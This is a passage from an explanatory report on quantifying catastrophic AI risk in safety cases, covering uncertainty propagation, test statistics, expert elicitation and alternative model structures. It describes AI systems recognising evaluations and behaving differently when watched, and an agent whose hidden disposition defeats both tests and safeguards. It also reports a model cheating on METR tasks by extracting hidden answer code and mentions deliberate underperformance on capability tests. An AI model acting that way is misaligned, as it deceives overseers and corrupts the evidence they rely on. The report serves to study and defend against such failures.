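A single sentence can contain both a parameter assumption and a structural one. "The safeguards miss about one attempt in ten" gives a miss rate, but it also suggests that the same rate applies to every sort of attempt. The assessors should split an entry like this if more data of the same kind would settle only part of it.

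The register should also show which inputs have a distribution and which the assessors hold fixed. At Yucca Mountain, that would have made it easier to notice that the earthquake hazard curve was missing from the ranking because nobody had varied it.

### First results for the example

The assessors think h could be ten times higher or lower than their central figure, and a and s three times higher or lower. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity is normally distributed, suits uncertainty expressed in multiples like these.

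| Input | Median | 90% interval | Standard deviation of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.400 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.033 to 0.3 | 0.668 |
| s | 0.1 | 0.033 to 0.3 | 0.668 |

The standard deviations in the last column are calculated from the intervals. On a normal curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean. For h, that distance is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.303, so the standard deviation is 2.303 ÷ 1.645, or 1.400. For a and s, it is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.099, so the standard deviation is 1.099 ÷ 1.645, or 0.668.

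When the assessors multiply the inputs, they add the logarithms. If their uncertainties about the three inputs are independent, the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, also add up:

variance = 1.960 + 0.446 + 0.446 = 2.852

The standard deviation of the logarithm of the risk is the square root of this, 1.689. The rest follows from standard formulas for the lognormal distribution:

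median risk = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

mean risk = 0.0001 × e^(2.852 ÷ 2) = 0.00042, or 4.2 in 10,000

95th percentile = 0.0001 × e^(1.645 × 1.689) = 0.0016, or 1.6 in 1,000

The threshold is ten times the median, which is 2.303 ÷ 1.689, or 1.36, standard deviations above it on a log scale. About 9% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point.

The mean is below 1 in 1,000, so the company's claim holds if the model is right. The 9% is the chance that the product of the three inputs' true values is above the threshold, not the chance of a catastrophe. Cases above the threshold account for about 63% of the mean.

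An assessor who takes the shortcut of multiplying the three central estimates gets 1 in 10,000, about a quarter of the mean. Multiplying the three upper limits instead gives 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 in 1,000. This is more than five times the 95th percentile, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be that high at once.

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so it can produce impossible probabilities above 1. The distribution for h does this about once in 2,000 draws. Capping all three inputs at 1 lowers the mean by about 1% and barely changes the other results.

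### What a clean test record supports

Some of these distributions can come from tests. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent does something dangerous in fewer than one task in 1,000. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% after ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995, trials. A record of 3,000 trials without a failure is therefore enough to reject a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher at the 95% confidence level. The earlier rule of thumb, three divided by the length of the record, comes from the same calculation, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

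At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, an agent that carries out a million tasks in five years could do something dangerous in 1,000 of them. For a 99.9% chance of completing all million tasks without a failure, the rate could be no higher than one in a billion, and the company would need about three billion failure-free trials to show that.

Testing is more practical for s because s doesn't have to be tiny. If the company stages 100 attempts and the safeguards miss ten, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 5% to 18%, which is already narrower than the range in the example.

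Clean trials provide evidence about h only if the disposition can appear in a test. They barely change the probability of a disposition that never appears in tests, such as that of the system in the earlier example that behaved differently outside them.

The trials must also represent real use and be independent of one another. If testers write 3,000 prompts by varying each of thirty situations a hundred ways, and the agent always treats the variations of a situation alike, they have effectively run only thirty trials. Even if every response is safe, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10%.

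### When nobody can justify a full prior

A 95% confidence level doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is low. To get such a probability, an assessor needs a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the rate before the tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews the standard calculation. The assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than some bound b is:

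P(rate ≤ b, and no failures in n trials) ÷ P(no failures in n trials)

If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, 2,994 trials without a failure, almost the same number as before, give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This uniform prior is much less cautious than it looks. It seems pessimistic because it gives the software only a 1% chance of failing on fewer than one task in 100.

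An assessor may have enough evidence to support a few statements about the rate but not the exact shape of a prior. Since 2011, Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the probabilities they can defend, such as the chance that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. They then consider every prior that agrees with those statements and report the least favourable result after updating on the test results.

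*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a general version of the problem and compares the result with that from a uniform prior. Under the uniform prior, an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 demands without failure needs 4,602 clean demands. The requirement rises to 46,861 if the assessor keeps only two facts about that prior: a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it is below 1 in 10,000. For the other points and claims Salako and Muhammad tried, the requirement ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000, while the uniform prior always required 4,602.

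Both calculations start from the same two probabilities, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the rest of the uniform prior's shape, which the assessor may have had no reason to choose. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the worst-case prior for the 46-demand claim puts nearly all its probability on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. A much higher rate would make the clean record less likely, and a much lower rate would make a failure in the next 46 demands less likely.

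Under this approach, a single failure can mean that no number of later successes guarantees any chance of future success. This happens when the assessor has stated only the probability that the software's chance of failure is below one particular value. The worst case then puts all the belief below that value on perfect software, which the failure has ruled out, and the rest on software that almost always fails. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for more detailed beliefs about the software's reliability.

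After a failed test, developers are likely to fix the fault and start counting tests again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix made no difference. An AI company that retrains its agent after a failed test should be at least as careful, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

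Conservative inference still requires judgement, because for extremely low failure rates the answer depends heavily on the beliefs the assessor states at the start. Salako and Muhammad also assume independent trials in their figures, and they report earlier findings that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. The method addresses parameter uncertainty by guarding against an unjustified prior within a given statistical model, but it cannot correct for unrepresentative trials.

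### Asking experts for numbers

Much of the evidence for h and a has to come from expert judgement. One well-documented way to collect it is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) describe how to use it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

Experts first investigate each question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers under code names and discuss the differences with a facilitator, who tries to bring out ambiguous wording and missing evidence without pressing for agreement. Afterward, each expert makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates.

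To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They give the limits first so that they consider extreme cases before settling on a best guess. Earlier research found that experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when they were given one.

Hemming and colleagues leave out the confidence question when asking for the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. They recommend asking about frequencies where possible, so the company could ask how many agents out of 1,000 would have a hidden disposition, and then use all four questions.

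The analyst has to put the intervals on a common scale. If an expert gives a best guess B, limits L and U, and confidence C, Hemming and colleagues stretch the interval to a standard level S in proportion:

lower limit = B − (B − L) × S ÷ C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S ÷ C

Suppose an expert gives h a best guess of 1% and is 80% sure that it lies between 0.17% and 6%. The formulas give a 90% interval from about 0.07% to 6.6%. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1% that fits the same answers has a 90% interval from about 0.1% to 10%, the range in the example. Hemming and colleagues use the formulas mainly so that experts can compare their answers during the discussion, and they find that fitted curves make little difference for that purpose. The choice matters more when estimating catastrophic risk, because the upper tail contributes so much of the mean.

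The best guess raises a similar problem, because the protocol doesn't define it as a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). Hemming and colleagues say they did not design the standard version to produce a full probability distribution. In the example's distribution for h, the mode is 0.14%, the median 1% and the mean 2.7%, so an analyst who misreads which one the expert meant could badly distort the result.

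Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with an estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the average was 10.16. The discussion brought the average down to 0.32, although only three experts changed their answers. The true figure was 0.14. Someone could count the starfish afterwards, but nobody can check an estimate of h in this way within the time available for a safety case.

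Researchers also disagree about how to combine the experts' answers. Hemming and colleagues average the experts' lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately. They acknowledge that a comparison covering 73 elicitation studies found this worked poorly compared with combining fitted distributions. Suppose one expert thinks s is between 0.1% and 1%, and another thinks it is between 10% and 30%. The averaged interval, from about 5% to 15.5%, leaves out everything the first expert thinks plausible and nearly three-quarters of the second expert's range. Combining the distributions keeps both opinions and shows that the experts disagree.

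### Propagating the uncertainty

The lognormal formulas work because the example only multiplies independent lognormal inputs. Most real models need Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this many times. One draw might give h = 0.004, a = 0.15 and s = 0.07, which gives a risk of 4.2 in 100,000. With 10,000 such draws, the average would have a standard error of about 4% of its value, and sorting the draws by risk would give the other results.

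This is a one-loop simulation. All the spread in its results comes from the assessors' uncertainty about the inputs, because the formula gives one risk for each set of inputs. A two-loop simulation, like the one in the Yucca Mountain assessment, separates this uncertainty from chance. The outer loop draws a set of inputs, and the inner loop simulates many possible futures with those inputs held fixed.

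In the company's example, the inner loop would only record how often a catastrophe happened. With enough repetitions, that share would approach h × a × s, so the formula makes the loop unnecessary. But if the assessors simulated only one future for each set of inputs, they would get a list of outcomes in which about 4.2 of every 10,000 were catastrophes. They could not tell from this list whether the risk was certainly 4.2 in 10,000 or had a 9% chance of being above the threshold.

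The second loop matters more when the harm can vary. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper uses one loop and mentions two-level simulation as a possible extension. They say their method allows claims such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages". However, their simulation varies the parameters and calculates an expected loss for each set of values, so X is their confidence that the expected loss exceeds $Y. The chance that damage in a particular year exceeds $Y also depends on luck, and they would need the inner loop to calculate it.

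### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has applied the method to a larger problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

Their method has six steps. After choosing the scenarios, they break each one down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They use incident data and expert review to estimate these values for attacks made without AI. They then choose indicators of AI capability, here the hacking task sets Cybench and BountyBench, and estimate how AI systems at different capability levels would change the values. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation.

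The researchers used IDEA to collect human estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular task but nothing harder, and then to estimate an input for attackers who had that system. There were ten inputs and five tasks for each, so every expert had to provide fifty estimates with intervals and reasons. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached agreed to take part.

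Because this took so much work, they used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. In the full model, the human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' answers did, in places more than ten times larger.

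Moderate disagreements can produce a gap of that size because the model multiplies its inputs. If one group's estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower than the other group's, its total would be only 2.7% as large (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The shape of the distributions also matters. The human experts' distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the middle half of the results. The mean in the company's example is also above the middle half, at about the 80th percentile.

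Oddly, in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI systems of late 2025 would lower the risk. This was partly because they thought AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than Murray and colleagues had used for attacks without AI, and cutting off an upper tail lowers the mean. If the company's assessors narrowed the range for h from a factor of ten to a factor of three without changing the median, the mean risk would fall from 4.2 to about 2 in 10,000.

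None of this shows that the human experts were right. One expert's estimate was only a third of the figure for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group average gave wider intervals, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Neither group can be checked against a record of real attacks, because there isn't one, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

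Sampling from one expert at a time preserves some of this disagreement. Each draw takes all its inputs from one expert's distributions, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. The spread in SaferAI's results still measures only parameter uncertainty, because every draw combines the inputs in the same way and makes no allowance for routes to success that the model leaves out.

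## Measuring uncertainty about the structure of the model

To find out how much a result depends on a model's structure, assessors need to compare the model with at least one that has a different structure. The company's register of assumptions is a good place to look for alternatives. For each entry marked "structure", the assessors can suppose that the assumption is false, work out how the model would change, and repeat the calculation with the same inputs wherever they still apply.

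### A cause that defeats both tests and safeguards

The assessors put s, the safeguards' miss rate, at about 0.1. But h covers only agents whose harmful disposition the tests missed. Such an agent might have passed because it can tell when somebody is watching, or because its harmful actions look like ordinary work, and the same trait could get it past the safeguards.

In this rival structure, whatever defeats the tests also defeats the safeguards, so s = 1 and the risk is simply h × a:

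median risk = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

mean risk = 0.001 × e^((1.960 + 0.446) ÷ 2) = 0.0033, or 3.3 in 1,000

The mean is eight times higher than in the original model and well above the company's limit of 1 in 1,000. More staged attempts won't show which structure is right if the people staging them lack the trait that matters.

Dependence doesn't always raise the risk. It does when several barriers all have to fail, but it can have the opposite effect when any one of several routes leads to harm. Murray and colleagues combine alternative routes in their methodology paper with a formula that assumes independence:

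chance that at least one route succeeds = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

If two routes each have a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19% when they are independent, but 10% when the same weakness opens both, so that they succeed or fail together.

Murray and colleagues also leave out a dependence that would have the opposite effect. They note that more attackers might try an attack if it were more likely to work, but their model doesn't link the number of attempts to the chance of success. Suppose there will be either 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each or 1,000 attempts with a 10% chance each, and both cases are equally likely. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 100, or 50.5. An analyst who multiplies the average number of attempts, 550, by the average chance of success, 5.5%, gets only about 30.

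### How risk builds up over time

Suppose an AI system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month, and its owner wants to run it for 60 months. If the system is either safe or dangerous from release, and a dangerous one would cause a catastrophe within the first month, the risk over 60 months is still 5%. If each month instead brings an independent 5% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

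The first month can't help the owner choose between these structures, because the probability of a quiet month was 95% under both. A quiet first year is more informative, because its probability was 95% under the first structure and only 54% under the second. After a quiet year, an assessor who started with equal confidence in both should give the second a probability of about 36%. That still leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe over the remaining four years.

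The same question arises when many copies of a system are running. If the danger lies in the trained model, sixty copies running for a month are either all safe or all dangerous. If it comes from rare inputs that each copy receives separately, the risk grows with the number of copies.

In the company's example, training fixes h once, but a could either be fixed once or grow with time. An agent that acts at its first opportunity will do so early or never, so extending the horizon from five years to ten leaves a at 0.1. If the chance of acting is the same every year, a rises to 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

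The company's model also leaves out the chance that somebody discovers the disposition before the agent acts on it. Suppose there is a two in three chance that the company would discover it at some point in the five years and withdraw the agent at once. If each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the period, discovery comes first in half of the cases where both would happen, and the risk falls by a third. Assessors who look only for dangers they have missed will never find a correction like this one, so their list of structures will be biased towards high risk.

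### Whether tests represent deployment

The register also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it would in deployment, which may be false if it can recognise a test. The evidence that models can recognise tests is stronger than the evidence about how they behave when they do.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed-source families did best. They measured how well models can tell the difference when asked, and did not study whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

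*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that 24 could recognise tests better than chance. It also measured whether the framing of a request changed the models' behaviour, and how far altering their internal signals could control that behaviour. These measures were only weakly related, with one significant correlation out of 15. The paper concludes that no single awareness score is a reliable proxy for safety in deployment.

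Some evidence connects recognising a test to safer behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, models voiced a suspicion that they were being tested in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes with visible reasoning, but the share was only 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it was suspicious and 39% of the others. Two other open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when they were suspicious. But suspicion didn't reliably make a model careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

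The comparison doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, since the most blatant hazards could also be the ones that look most like tests. Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that such experiments have changed safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested. Counting the suspicions that models put into words could therefore miss some of the effect.

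For ordinary failures, the correction might be small. If a model had DeepSeek's two failure rates and suspected it was being tested in a fifth of test episodes but never in deployment, testers would measure a failure rate of 36% when the true rate was 39%. The shared-cause structure describes a more extreme case, an agent that passes every test and then gets past every safeguard. Results averaged over current models can show that the mechanism exists, but they don't establish how probable that case is.

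Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested much less often in simulated deployments than in traditional evaluations, and about as often as in production. A company that tested its agent this way would have some reason to give the shared-cause structure less weight, though an agent can also get past tests without recognising them.

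### The curve behind a capability score

Even the inputs to a risk model depend on structural choices, because somebody has to decide how to turn raw test results into a number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's analysts estimate it by fitting a curve to results from about 230 tasks:

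chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log H − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) tried eleven alternatives to this fitting method. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the time horizon by up to 35% and raised the horizon for 80% success by up to 100%. These differences came from defensible modelling choices. METR had separately corrected a mistake in its original method, and that correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

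With the standard curve, better performance on short tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When the analyst altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope gentler, which raises the estimate for long tasks.

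The analyst also checked how well each curve predicted groups of tasks left out of the fitting. A version with the same slope for every model did best, but several others were roughly tied behind it, so the data could not single out one curve. The choice of curve mattered less here than the choice of tasks, since most of the alternatives gave results within METR's published confidence intervals. Those intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction because the set of tasks is small.

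When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

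METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The second and third both fall outside the interval around the first, so a reader who saw only the standard result could not tell how much it depended on the treatment of cheating. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

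### Averaging over the structures

Once assessors have two or more structures, they can give each one a structure weight, which is the probability that it is the right one to use. If structure k has weight wₖ and mean risk mₖ, then:

overall mean risk = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + …

With a weight of 10% on the shared-cause structure and 90% on the original model, the company's mean risk is 0.9 × 0.00042 + 0.1 × 0.0033, or 7.1 in 10,000. This is still below the limit, but the shared-cause structure contributes nearly half of the risk despite its small weight.

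The method requires the structures to be mutually exclusive, the weights to add up to one, and every structure to calculate the same quantity. The assessors can then update the weights by multiplying each one by the probability that its structure gave to the new evidence and rescaling the results to add up to one. The earlier example updated the weights this way after a quiet year.

If assessors weight every structure equally because they have no better basis for choosing weights, the mean risk depends on how they draw up the list. With equal weights on the company's two structures, the mean risk is 1.9 in 1,000 and the claim fails. If somebody adds four trivial variations of the original model and weights all six structures equally, the mean falls to 0.9 in 1,000 and the claim passes, although nobody has learned anything new. Near-copies should share a single weight.

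The average also hides disagreement between the structures. Two structures that both gave roughly 7.1 in 10,000 could have produced the same mean, so a decision-maker would probably want to know that these structures disagreed.

### Adding a discrepancy term

Assessors who can't describe a rival structure may still expect their model to be wrong by some amount. They can add a term, δ, for the gap between the model and reality:

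log of the true risk = log of the model's risk + δ

If δ is normally distributed around zero, the model is as likely to be too high as too low, and the standard deviation of δ measures how far off it might be. Suppose the company's assessors are 90% confident that structural errors make their answer at most ten times too high or too low. This is the same spread as for h, so it adds 1.960 to the variance of the logarithm. The median risk is unchanged, but the mean is multiplied by e^(1.960 ÷ 2), or about 2.7, and rises to 1.1 in 1,000, so the company's claim fails. With a factor of three instead of ten, the mean would be 5.2 in 10,000. The claim holds as long as the factor is below about nine.

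The assessors would need a record of how far off similar models had been to choose the factor by more than instinct, and no such record exists for models of AI catastrophe. METR has one for an input to its own work, the time a human takes to complete a task. When nobody has been timed on a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, and METR compared some of these estimates with later timings. About 80% were within a factor of four.

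Even with data, an analyst may struggle to separate δ from ordinary parameter error. If a model predicts five incidents and ten occur, one of its inputs could be too low, or it could omit a cause of incidents. The total doesn't show which, and an analyst who attributes the gap to the wrong source will make poor predictions when conditions change.

A discrepancy measured in testing may also not apply in deployment. A single spread around the model's answer poorly describes the shared cause, which would make all the safeguards useless at once. The spread gives the company no indication of what to investigate.

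### Reporting each structure separately

The assessors could decline to combine the structures and show all the results.

| | Mean risk | 95th percentile | Chance that the risk is above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.2 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 1,000 | 9% |
| Shared cause | 3.3 in 1,000 | 1.3 in 100 | 50% |
| Average, with 10% on the shared cause | 7.1 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 13% |

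The first two rows need no structure weights, and they show clearly that the decision depends on the shared cause, but they don't determine what the company should do. A regulator could add a rule that every structure on the list must meet the limit. This amounts to using the worst structure, and the company's claim would fail under it.

The result of the worst-case rule depends on which structures are on the list. A critic can make any system fail by adding a structure, however unlikely, that leads to a bad enough outcome, and a developer can make its own system pass by leaving out a structure under which it would fail. Somebody therefore has to decide which structures are plausible enough to include, which amounts to giving the rest zero weight. The rule makes more sense when there are only a few serious candidates and a mistake would be irreversible.

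### Belief and plausibility

A 10% weight could mean that the assessors have good evidence for that figure, or that they had little evidence but had to give a number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probability handles the second case badly and recommends two other quantities, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a proposition, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

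Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. The other three sides are hidden. The belief that a roll will give a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides could have stars too. Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance:

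belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Very different triplets can give the same probability. Lohn points out that a 25% estimate of AI-caused extinction is compatible with both [0.25, 0.75, 0], which assigns nothing to ignorance, and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which assigns almost everything to it.

For the company, suppose an assessor gives the shared cause the triplet [0.05, 0.70, 0.25], so belief is 5% and plausibility is 30%. If the assessor treats these as lower and upper bounds on the structure weight, the mean risk is between 0.56 and 1.3 in 1,000. The company's limit is inside that range, so the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the claim holds.

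Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst combines conflicting sources. He gives the example of two witnesses, one 80% reliable and the other 75%, who accuse different people of the same murder. If their reliability were independent, there would be a 60% chance that both are reliable, even though they can't both be right. An analyst can discard that case and rescale the rest, which raises the first suspect's share from 20% to 50% but ignores 60% of the original probability. Experts on AI risk disagree at least as sharply. In a study Lohn cites, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%.

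Assessors can report ignorance more simply by giving a range of probabilities. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says that a model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of 40%. It also recommends rating the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. Both methods still require someone to choose the numbers by judgement, and a decision-maker needs a further rule when the range includes the limit.

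### Arbitrary weights and an incomplete list

A sceptic could object that this precision is false, because nobody has data from which to calculate a 10% chance of a shared cause, and another assessor could just as easily have said 1% or 40%. The list of structures is also bound to be incomplete, so an assessor whose weights add up to one is claiming more knowledge than anybody has.

The assessors can answer the first complaint by working backwards from the decision. They don't need to know the exact weight, only whether it is high enough to matter. If the original model has mean m₁, the rival has mean m₂ and the limit is L, the break-even weight is:

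w = (L − m₁) ÷ (m₂ − m₁)

The claim holds if the chance of a shared cause is below (0.001 − 0.00042) ÷ (0.0033 − 0.00042), or about 20%. Assessors who put that chance at 1% and at 10% can therefore agree that the claim holds, if they accept the rest of the calculation. Someone who puts it at 40% disagrees with them about the decision, and they can concentrate on that disagreement. If most assessors' estimates are near 20%, the company doesn't know whether it meets its limit.

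The break-even weight depends on the parameters. Narrowing the range for h to a factor of three would cut the original model's mean to about 2 in 10,000 and the shared cause's mean to 1.6 in 1,000, which would raise the break-even weight to about 59%. Evidence about a parameter can therefore make a structural disagreement matter less, even without helping to resolve it.

The incomplete list is a harder problem. The assessors can hold back some probability, r, for the possibility that a route to catastrophe exists that is not in any of their structures. If the risk would then be u:

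total risk = (1 − r) × modelled risk + r × u

Suppose an unmodelled route would carry a risk of 1 in 100 over the five years. With the average at 7.1 in 10,000, the total reaches the limit when the reserve r is about 3%. If the route would carry a risk of 1 in 10, the total reaches the limit when r is only 0.3%.

The reserve matters most for claims of very low risk. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the limit is 1 in 10 million a year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has missed something, and the risk in that case is 1 in 10,000 a year, this possibility alone contributes 1 in 10 million a year, which is the entire limit. Reducing the calculated risk can't bring the total below that contribution.

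This only partly answers the sceptic. No experiment measures r or u directly, and an assessor can get almost any answer by changing them. But leaving out the reserve is the same as setting r to zero, which is harder to defend than most other values. A stated reserve also gives reviewers something to challenge, and they can use the break-even figure to see how confident the company needs to be in the list.

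Murray and colleagues do set their equivalent of the reserve to zero. In a network of causes like theirs, analysts normally add a "leak" term at each step for causes that the model leaves out. For alternative routes, it would change the formula to:

1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

With two routes at 1% each, a leak of 1% raises the total from about 2% to 3%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak term is important and that they haven't included every path to success, but they omit it to keep their first models simple. The omission affects the total more when the listed routes are unlikely, as they should be in any system claimed to be safe.

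Murray and colleagues also identify a structural problem that could affect all their models at once. The models take AI capability scores as inputs and assume they are accurate. But testers may fail to draw out everything an AI system can do, either because they don't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperforms. Every model that uses the scores would then underestimate the risk, so adding more attack scenarios would not average the error away. Murray and colleagues expect that the estimated probability of this failure would dominate every other parameter if they included it in the models, but they haven't yet done so.

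### Confidence in the argument itself

A safety case connects its risk model to a conclusion through a series of claims, and the structure of that series can also be wrong. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined how doubt about the claims adds up. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging confidence in them, to part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to cause serious harm through cyberattacks.

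The part they studied had only seven components. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each. They got the same answer from two methods. One adds up the doubts, so that seven doubts of 0.7% make a total of about 5%. The other multiplies the confidences:

0.993⁷ = 0.952

Barrett and colleagues note that this applies when an argument's components are independent and must all hold. If all seven doubts came from the same worry, 95% confidence in each would be enough. In either case, the chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the doubts.

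They suggest that a developer might do better to support one claim with several different arguments. Two independent arguments that are each 80% likely to be sound would give 96% confidence that at least one is sound. But safety arguments about AI often share a premise. If both arguments assume that the tests represent deployment, and there is a 10% chance that this is false, the figure falls to 89%. Adding more arguments with the same premise could not raise it above 90%.

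Barrett and colleagues keep confidence in an argument separate from any probability stated in its conclusion. They compare this confidence to trust in a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. For a catastrophe, a decision-maker has to combine the two by asking how high the risk would be if the argument failed.

In the company's case, 95% confidence would not be enough. If a failed argument meant a risk of 1 in 100, the 5% doubt would contribute 5 in 10,000, and adding the average from both structures would bring the total to about 1.2 in 1,000. To stay within its limit, the company would need roughly 97% confidence in the argument, or about 99.55% in each component if there were seven. Barrett and colleagues think such levels would be very hard to reach for claims that depend on judgements about the future, and they expect it to be harder still for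 a full safety case, which would have many more components.

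## Ranking inputs by their contribution to risk

The company's assessors are unsure about h, a, s and the choice of structure, and they can't investigate all four equally. To set priorities, they could rank the four by how much each contributes to the risk, by how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the estimate, or by whether learning more about each could change the company's decision. The first two rankings can differ. If the assessors knew that the safeguards missed exactly one attempt in ten, the miss rate would add nothing to the uncertainty, but halving it would still halve the risk. The third ranking also depends on what evidence the company could collect, so the next section covers it.

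### What drives the level of risk

Reactor risk analysts have two standard measures of how much a component matters to the level of risk. If R is the calculated risk and p is the probability that the component fails, then:

Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R when p = 0) ÷ R

Birnbaum importance = (R when p = 1) − (R when p = 0)

A component's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that would disappear if that component never failed. In the company's original model it is 100% for h, a and s, because a catastrophe needs all three events. The measure is more useful when there are several routes to harm. If theft of the agent added a separate risk of 0.8 in 10,000 to the original 4.2 in 10,000, theft would have an importance of 16%, and h, a and s would have 84% each.

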